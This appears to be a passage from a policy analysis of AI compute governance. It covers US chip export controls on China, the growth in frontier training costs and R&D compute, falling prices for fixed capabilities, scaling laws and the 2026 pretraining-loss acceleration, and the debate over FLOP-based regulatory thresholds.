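Through 2025, the controls left China with fewer AI chips and made it pay more for them, though they worked less well than the law on paper would suggest. They did not stop China from training advanced models. The record therefore supports the premise that an authority can make chips scarce and expensive for a large country. It does not support the stronger premise that an authority can cut such a country off, partly because Washington never consistently tried.

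From 2026 on, China's share will be a less reliable sign of whether US controls work, because it could also be low if Beijing turns away hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington has agreed to sell.

### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Farrell and Newman expected states that feared a cutoff to look for ways around the hub. Critics of the chip export controls similarly argue that each time Washington uses a chokepoint, it gives China another reason to build a replacement, and that the chokepoint eventually disappears. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that American policymakers had stopped disputing this and implicitly accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside of the controls.

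The argument is stronger for some controls than for others. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while restrictions on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. A government that bans the chips but lets engineers keep servicing the machines increases demand for Huawei's chips and helps Huawei meet it. Rhodium Group's point about Dutch and Japanese servicing is therefore more damaging to the American strategy than the general complaint about self-reliance.

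It is hard to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. Beijing was spending heavily on chips before 2022, and CXMT was founded before the controls. The controls seem to have had a clearer effect on Chinese buyers, such as the chip factories that turned to domestic tools.

Early evidence from the H200 weakens the argument, made by some opponents of the controls, that Washington should sell China more chips to keep it dependent. When Washington reopened sales with the H200, a much better chip than the H20, several large Chinese internet companies took about 10,000 each, but Beijing blocked most of the rest even though the country was short of compute. A new license may not reassure a government that has already decided a supplier is unreliable.

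Beijing's choice sacrifices a lot of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI compute to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory, because Nvidia's output is growing much faster. The controls can speed up China's work on its own chips while the gap in computing power keeps widening. The critics will be right about the chokepoint itself only if Chinese suppliers eventually make enough good memory and processors to replace what the country has given up, and so far they are not close.

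## The rising cost of training frontier models

As Khan and Mann expected in April 2020, the cost of training a frontier model has climbed steeply, even for companies not subject to the export controls that made AI chips more expensive in China. This matters because a rule aimed at expensive training runs spares universities and small companies only while they cannot afford such runs.

"The cost of training" can mean three things. The cost of the final training run covers only the computation that produces the released model. The cost of R&D compute covers everything a developer computes along the way, including experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. The cost of a fixed capability is the cost of matching a given level of performance, such as the level GPT-3 reached in 2020. Final runs and R&D compute have become much more expensive, while any fixed capability has become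 much cheaper.

### What one training run costs

Chips are reused after a training run, so their full price should not be attributed to one model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates each run's amortized cost, which counts only the value the hardware lost during training and the electricity.

The training cost estimates start with the price of the chips, add the rest of the server (typically another 64%) and then add 23% for the network that connects the servers. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, about 28% a year. The electricity cost is the chips' rated power multiplied by the share of it that chips typically draw, an allowance for cooling, the hours of training and the price per kilowatt-hour.

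The hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would have cost about $800 million to buy. If the chips had been on the market for two years when training began, they would have been worth about $420 million, and three months of training would have used up about $33 million of that. Electricity would have added a few million. The paper's own estimate is $40 million, a twentieth of the purchase price.

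Amortized cost is the right measure of what a training run consumes, but a newcomer that has to buy its own machines faces a barrier closer to their purchase price. That barrier is now far higher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. A developer can avoid this by renting, but estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high as amortized ones.

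Any single cost estimate is rough. Cottier and colleagues think their estimates are right within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and within a factor of five for those trained on Google's TPUs, which had no market price because Google did not sell them at the time. Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4, yet its estimated cost is only $30 million, because Google avoids the high markup on GPUs and its chips had already lost more than half their value when training began.

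### How fast the cost has grown

The paper applied this method to 45 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. Their cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The accounting method makes little difference, since cloud prices give 2.6-fold growth and hardware purchase prices give 2.5-fold. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the rate more, to 2.9-fold. At 2.4-fold growth a year, GPT-4's $40 million would become about $1.3 billion after four years, so the paper forecast that the largest run in 2027 would cost over $1 billion.

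The same estimates suggest that Khan and Mann were premature in putting the cost of a leading model at tens of millions of dollars in 2020. The most expensive run before April 2020 in Epoch AI's list of large models is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and cost about $4 million. GPT-3 followed at about $2 million, and its whole development, including staff, probably cost less than $10 million. GPT-4 was the first model on the list to pass $10 million. If the estimate for OpenAI Five is too low by a factor of four, that run cost about $16 million, and the 2020 claim might just have been true of the most expensive run, but it still describes 2023 better.

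In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, higher than the older figure of 2.4-fold that still accompanies its list of model costs. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies costs by about 80 and the higher one by about 525. Epoch AI does not state the period or method behind the 3.5, but it can be checked against two of its other figures. The cost of a run is roughly the number of operations times the price of each. Compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Cost should therefore grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4-fold a year.

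This checks whether the three numbers are consistent but does not independently confirm them, because all three come from Epoch AI. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Cottier and colleagues assumed slower chip improvement in the earlier years, about 1.38-fold a year, but using that rate would raise the estimate of cost growth only to 3.6 times a year. The uncertainty about compute growth matters more, because Epoch AI's range of four to six times a year corresponds to cost growth of 2.7 to 4.0 times a year.

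Another check is to compare the most expensive language models of their time, using the amortized costs in Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run | Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $6.5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $1.9 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $1.0 million |

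The cost grew about 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 3.0-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, between the published rates of 2.4 and 3.5. Over the whole period, the price of an operation fell about 1.44-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for chips. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year rather than fivefold, which accounts for most of the difference from 3.5. The 2.4-fold rate also covers image and game-playing systems from years when compute grew differently. Three models with heavily rounded costs are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but threefold a year seems a reasonable working figure for the very largest language models.

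This premise would have counted as false if the cost of frontier training runs had stayed flat or fallen for several years. That had not happened by July 2025, when the most expensive known run cost more than a hundred times as much as the most expensive one known in early 2020.

### Pricing Grok 4

Grok 4 is the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a compute estimate, so a good deal depends on getting its price right. A simple formula converts compute into money. It appears in Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter:

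cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. The part in parentheses is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, or 3,600 seconds.

An H100-class chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilization it performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 468 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $0.94 billion.

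Epoch AI's published estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, about half as much. The difference comes from the number of chip-hours, not the hourly price, which Epoch AI assumed to be $1.90 to $2.20. Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for 102 days, based on what was known about Grok 3 and how far xAI seemed to have scaled up from it. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, the chips would have needed a utilization of about 57%.

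That is high, since Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Their range is for the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower connections, so an H100 might do somewhat better. xAI may also have done some of the work at 8-bit precision, which is faster. At the 8-bit speed Denain and Wu use for the H800, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 246 million hours would require 37% utilization. One of the inputs could also be wrong, since both the operations and the hours rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

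Epoch AI also estimated the run's cost from depreciation and electricity, and again got $490 million. The agreement gives some support to the hourly price, but not to the figure of 246 million hours, which both calculations use. Electricity was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

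If $0.94 billion is closer to correct, the forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2027 had almost come true by mid-2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had expected it even sooner. Cottier and colleagues cite an April 2024 interview in which he said that a single run would probably cost close to $1 billion that year. The best-documented candidate for such a run is GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, each costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million. The low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, so Amodei could have been right, but he was probably early.

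The forecast of a billion-dollar training run had probably come true by December 2026, but no public estimate shows whether it had, and frontier developers have mostly stopped disclosing the information needed to confirm it. If the record cost had kept growing from Grok 4's $500 million, it would now be about $1.7 billion at the 2.4-fold annual rate and $2.9 billion at the 3.5-fold rate. Budgets are large enough for such runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half of that went to R&D and final runs took a tenth of the R&D share, OpenAI's final runs would cost $2.5 billion in total, split among several models.

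### Everything besides the final run

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at various scales, generates training data and abandons models that disappoint. Outsiders rarely learn what this costs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models, then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

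| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Developers pay for a model's compute months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released about a quarter later. They priced the Chinese companies' final runs with the formula above. Because nobody outside the companies knows the utilization or hourly price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values and reported the middle of the results.

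Each percentage is uncertain for a different reason. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator that cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending excludes hardware it owns, so its true share may be smaller than 12.3%.

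OpenAI's R&D total comes from documents it gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure. If it meant three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would be about 8% of it. None of these corrections would make final runs the majority of any company's spending.

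The shares are of spending, not of computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, than during a final run, when engineers work hard to keep them busy. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The price of a final run also understates the gap in spending between developers. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute but only about 15 times as much on final runs. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but OpenAI's spending that year implies a factor of about ten. Their range counts only work toward a particular model, whereas OpenAI's factor includes basic research and abandoned projects, which a frontier developer also has to pay for.

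R&D compute has risen at least as clearly as the cost of final runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of developing a model, including experiments, rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute of every kind in 2023. In 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used, its R&D compute alone cost $4.1 billion, more than nine times as much. That was more than it spent on inference, and more than on staff and everything else combined. The 2025 figures are the company's own projections from December of that year.

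If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a competitor that already knows could get similar results for much less. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of distillation, which here means extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so the idea remains plausible but unproven.

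### The objection from falling prices

Critics of the cost premise can argue that capability gets cheaper so fast that cost should never be a barrier for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) provides the best numbers for this argument. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

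In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

The rate of decline varies by task. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. It also falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition removes it. Part of the early decline may therefore come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Earlier work found an even wider spread between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one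 mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

All of these figures are prices for running a trained model, not for training one. A customer who pays four hundredths of a cent for an answer covers a tiny share of the training cost, because the developer spreads that cost over an enormous number of answers. OpenAI, which made the old score so cheap in the GPQA example, has one of the largest compute budgets in the world. Users can pay low prices even when developers spend heavily, and those prices may even depend on that spending if making small models good takes expensive research.

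Cheaper inference reduces some training costs, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both require a model to produce many answers. But developers have responded to the lower cost per unit of training by doing more of it.

Training a model to a fixed level of performance has also become cheaper, which supports the objection more directly than the inference figures do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Renting the compute to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

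These cases imply that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen three- to fourfold a year, roughly as fast as the cost of frontier training runs has risen. GPU performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ImageNet score every nine months. Together, these gains cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, which is consistent with the cases. It is less certain that language models follow the same rate, because the algorithmic gains were measured on image recognition.

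### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that efficiency helps all developers, including the richest. In their model, a developer invests an amount of money i, which buys a quantity of compute f_h(i) that depends on the available hardware. Algorithms then turn that compute into performance, so that p = f_a(f_h(i)). When hardware or algorithms improve, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher performance with the money it already spends, which the paper calls the performance effect.

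Suppose efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, a small developer spends $10 million on a training run, and a leading developer spends $100 million. The table shows what each run would have cost at year-0 efficiency. In the last column, the leader also raises its spending 3.5-fold a year.

| Year | Small developer, constant spending | Leader, constant spending | Leader, rising spending |
|---|---|---|---|
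| 0 | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $35 million | $350 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | $123 million | $1.2 billion | $15 billion |

Within two years the small developer passes the leader's starting level. By then the leader is still ten times ahead if its spending has stayed constant, and more than a hundred times ahead if it has risen. So the objection is right that smaller developers can soon reach any given capability, but it doesn't follow that they can reach the frontier.

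The basic argument assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues recognized that all three assumptions are unrealistic. Leading developers increased their spending faster than others and had begun to keep their best methods secret, and both trends widen the gap. But anyone can rent access to a leading model, download one that its developer has released, or try to steal one.

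These shortcuts seem to matter a great deal. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, a developer with MiniMax's R&D budget would need nearly three years to match OpenAI through efficiency alone. Yet the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The developers of those open-weight models must either spend much more than MiniMax did or learn a lot from the leading developers.

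The table shows the leaders' advantage in effective compute, not how much better their models are as a result. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the argument and did not estimate the slopes, so the argument can't predict how large the leaders' advantage in performance will be. That advantage disappears where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have hardly improved them since. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled device needs to recognize only a few commands and a better speech model doesn't make it more useful. In trading or litigation, by contrast, even a small lead over an opponent can be worth a lot.

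The cost barrier is therefore fairly secure for rules about the most capable models at any given time, as long as extra spending still improves them, but it is only temporary for rules about a particular dangerous capability. If a capability first appears in a training run that costs $500 million and the cost falls 3.5-fold a year, reproducing it will cost $5 million in less than four years. Some dangerous capabilities may never be expensive. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a three-thousandth of GPT-3's total, and that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon.

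## Compute as the driver and the measure of capability

The fifth premise has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that more compute, used well, yields more capable AI. The strong form is that officials can judge how capable or dangerous a model is from its training compute. Concentration, chokepoints and rising cost matter only if the weak form is true, because otherwise it would make little difference who owned the chips. Legal thresholds counted in FLOP need the strong form, or something close to it. Biological tools like AlphaFold, which take little compute to train, are a problem for the strong form.

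### What scaling laws predict

Both forms drew their scientific support from scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that prediction error fell smoothly as they added compute, data and parameters. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), they fitted the formula

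L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or average prediction error. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other constants come from experiments, which gave about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade off model size against the amount of text. At the best balance, those values imply that ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by about 30%.

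Each cut in loss therefore takes more compute than the one before, and steady growth in compute should produce a curve that gradually flattens. The formula also allows two models trained with equal compute to differ a good deal. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about as much compute. So even in 2022 a FLOP count indicated only what a competent developer could achieve with the methods of the day. The laws also predict only loss, not which tasks a model will be able to do.

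### Reasoning models and the pause in pretraining

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Developers train such models with heavy reinforcement learning after pretraining.

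This gave developers two more ways to turn compute into capability, one of which, using more compute to run the model, is not included in a count of training compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶. The longer answer is often much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

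Capabilities rose faster after the change. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated the speedup at 90% and dated it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to help. Several things changed within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more compute at inference, and Epoch AI does not claim to separate their effects. One of the four measures it checked showed no speedup. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

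nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in December 2026, noticed that the 2024 speedup was really a speedup in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace, but only from late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups, it took effect at the two companies about a year apart, and neither speedup needed a jump in the size of pretraining runs.

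Growth in pretraining compute had paused. Earlier GPT releases had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last, and a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed people who expected the trend to continue. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

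OpenAI did not have enough chips for a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's. GPT-4 took around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 does about three times as much work as an A100, so the larger run would need some 800,000 H100s for the same period. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Even a less demanding plan would have tied up about half of them for three months. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning offered similar gains for far less money. Transformer therefore called the pause temporary, and Josh You expected the first 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run in 2027.

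The episode counts against the strong form more than the weak one. OpenAI was short of compute and chose the way to improve its models that used the least of it, as a company would when compute matters. But the largest pretraining run no longer produced the best model, either at OpenAI or across the industry. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

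### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining then sped up again. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their pretraining losses and use them to set shared safety standards.

OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), which means that the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about 37%. The average was about 40% for GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, and about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761.

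Most of the improvement in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, whereas scaling laws would have predicted a flattening curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in its account of the debate, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives a wide uncertainty range for the speedup, roughly 4 to 10 times.

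The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code, and newer models may simply have trained on more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the numbers if uncorrected. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, reports that losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together across 19 open-weight models, which is some reassurance about testing on code.

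Anthropic's data provide a better check and show a much smaller speedup. Kaplan (2026), who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief scientist, published the test losses of the company's models on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figures reported by 机器之心 fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 they fall from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, if Anthropic's best unreleased model is included. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test data, so their losses are not comparable, but their speedups are. Anthropic's loss fell about 2.4 times as fast as before, and OpenAI's fell about seven times as fast.

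That difference fits an explanation gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model of around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used the computing capacity it had accumulated. This would explain why OpenAI's break was sharp, since a company that had never stalled would show only a mild one. It is the simplest explanation so far, though it doesn't show that the faster pace will end once the backlog is gone.

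### How much is compute and how much is method?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, but Raschka would have preferred to see it plotted against training FLOP. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from compute and how much from better methods, although simple arithmetic rules out some answers.

Over a short stretch of a scaling curve, loss falls by about the same amount each time compute grows by a given factor. If compute alone caused the decline before and after the break, a decline 7.1 times as steep requires the old yearly growth factor raised to the power of 7.1. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year, like the industry's largest runs, it would have had to grow about 90,000-fold a year after the break, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 18-fold a year would be enough,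 and a company with a lot of new chips might manage that for a few months. So compute could explain much of OpenAI's break, but only if the years before it were as stagnant as gw suggests.

Earlier progress is easier to separate into its causes, because researchers can retrain old models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold over the period, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well short of the fivefold annual growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020.

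The test has an important limit, which the study acknowledges. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and many improvements to model design matter mainly because they keep very large runs from breaking down. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The benefit of such a technique depends on both the method and the amount of compute, so it can't be divided exactly between them.

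Anthropic's leaders think that methods have recently mattered more. McCandlish, also a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper and now a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, though a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Some of the strongest models of 2026 therefore took less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4 the year before, which was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

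Although Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing efficient, McCandlish concluded that the law should cover more of its models, which would burden the company.

If the recent gains came mostly from compute, both forms of the premise would survive, and the 2025 pause would be an interruption. If they came mostly from methods, a FLOP count would become less meaningful each year, because 10²⁶ operations would produce a better model each time methods improved. The weak form could still survive, because finding better methods takes many experiments, which need compute. Kaplan makes the same distinction. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, but that he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Spending figures for frontier developers support his view, since most of their R&D compute already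 goes to work other than final training runs.

The weak form has therefore held, though progress now depends on a developer's total compute rather than the size of a single training run. Developers with far less compute have come close to the frontier but have mostly stayed some months behind it. The strong form held until about 2024. Up to then, ranking general-purpose models by training compute would have put them in roughly the right order of capability, but that ranking is now unreliable even among a single company's models.

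Pretraining loss might be a better measure of capability than compute, since it at least captures improvements in data and design. The table lists it beside the capability scores that 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
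| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov estimated how much improvement such a limit would miss in open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed pretraining loss, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. Kaplan also worries that developers could deliberately make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers never see it.

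Loss is also a poor predictor of particular dangers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, quotes Pachocki as linking losses below 0.8 to the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics", but he made the link after those capabilities had appeared. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

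### Thresholds counted in operations

Policymakers adopted compute thresholds when the strong form of the premise still looked sound. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

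In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that contained the American threshold. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, came out the following month.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a number fixed in law will soon be wrong. Small recent models were already beating large older ones. For example, Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, scored below an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 on a public leaderboard. Falcon had taken about five times as much compute to train, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. She also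 warned that the thresholds would not account for gains made after training, through extra compute at inference or access to tools, and that developers could not easily say which operations to count when they build one model with the help of another. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to be updated as the field changed and to form part of a broader index of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds, but for a narrower purpose. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not decide which precautions a developer must take. They argued that it should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. For that purpose it has advantages over other measures, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily, and an outside party can in principle verify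 it. Capability tests are more informative, but nobody can run them until the model is built.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler had the stronger argument, because most of Hooker's examples compared models from different years, and a filter aimed at the newest and largest models did not need FLOP counts to mean the same thing for old and new models. The events of 2025 and 2026 support Hooker. A first filter can catch some harmless models, since closer review will clear them, but it should not miss dangerous ones, which get no further review. If several of the strongest models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a filter at 10²⁶ fails at the one purpose its defenders proposed for it. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

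Lowering the compute threshold would make the filter stricter for a while. Anthropic has urged this since June 2026, recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers' models. If algorithms improve as fast as they once did in image recognition, their progress would offset a tenfold reduction in two and a half years.

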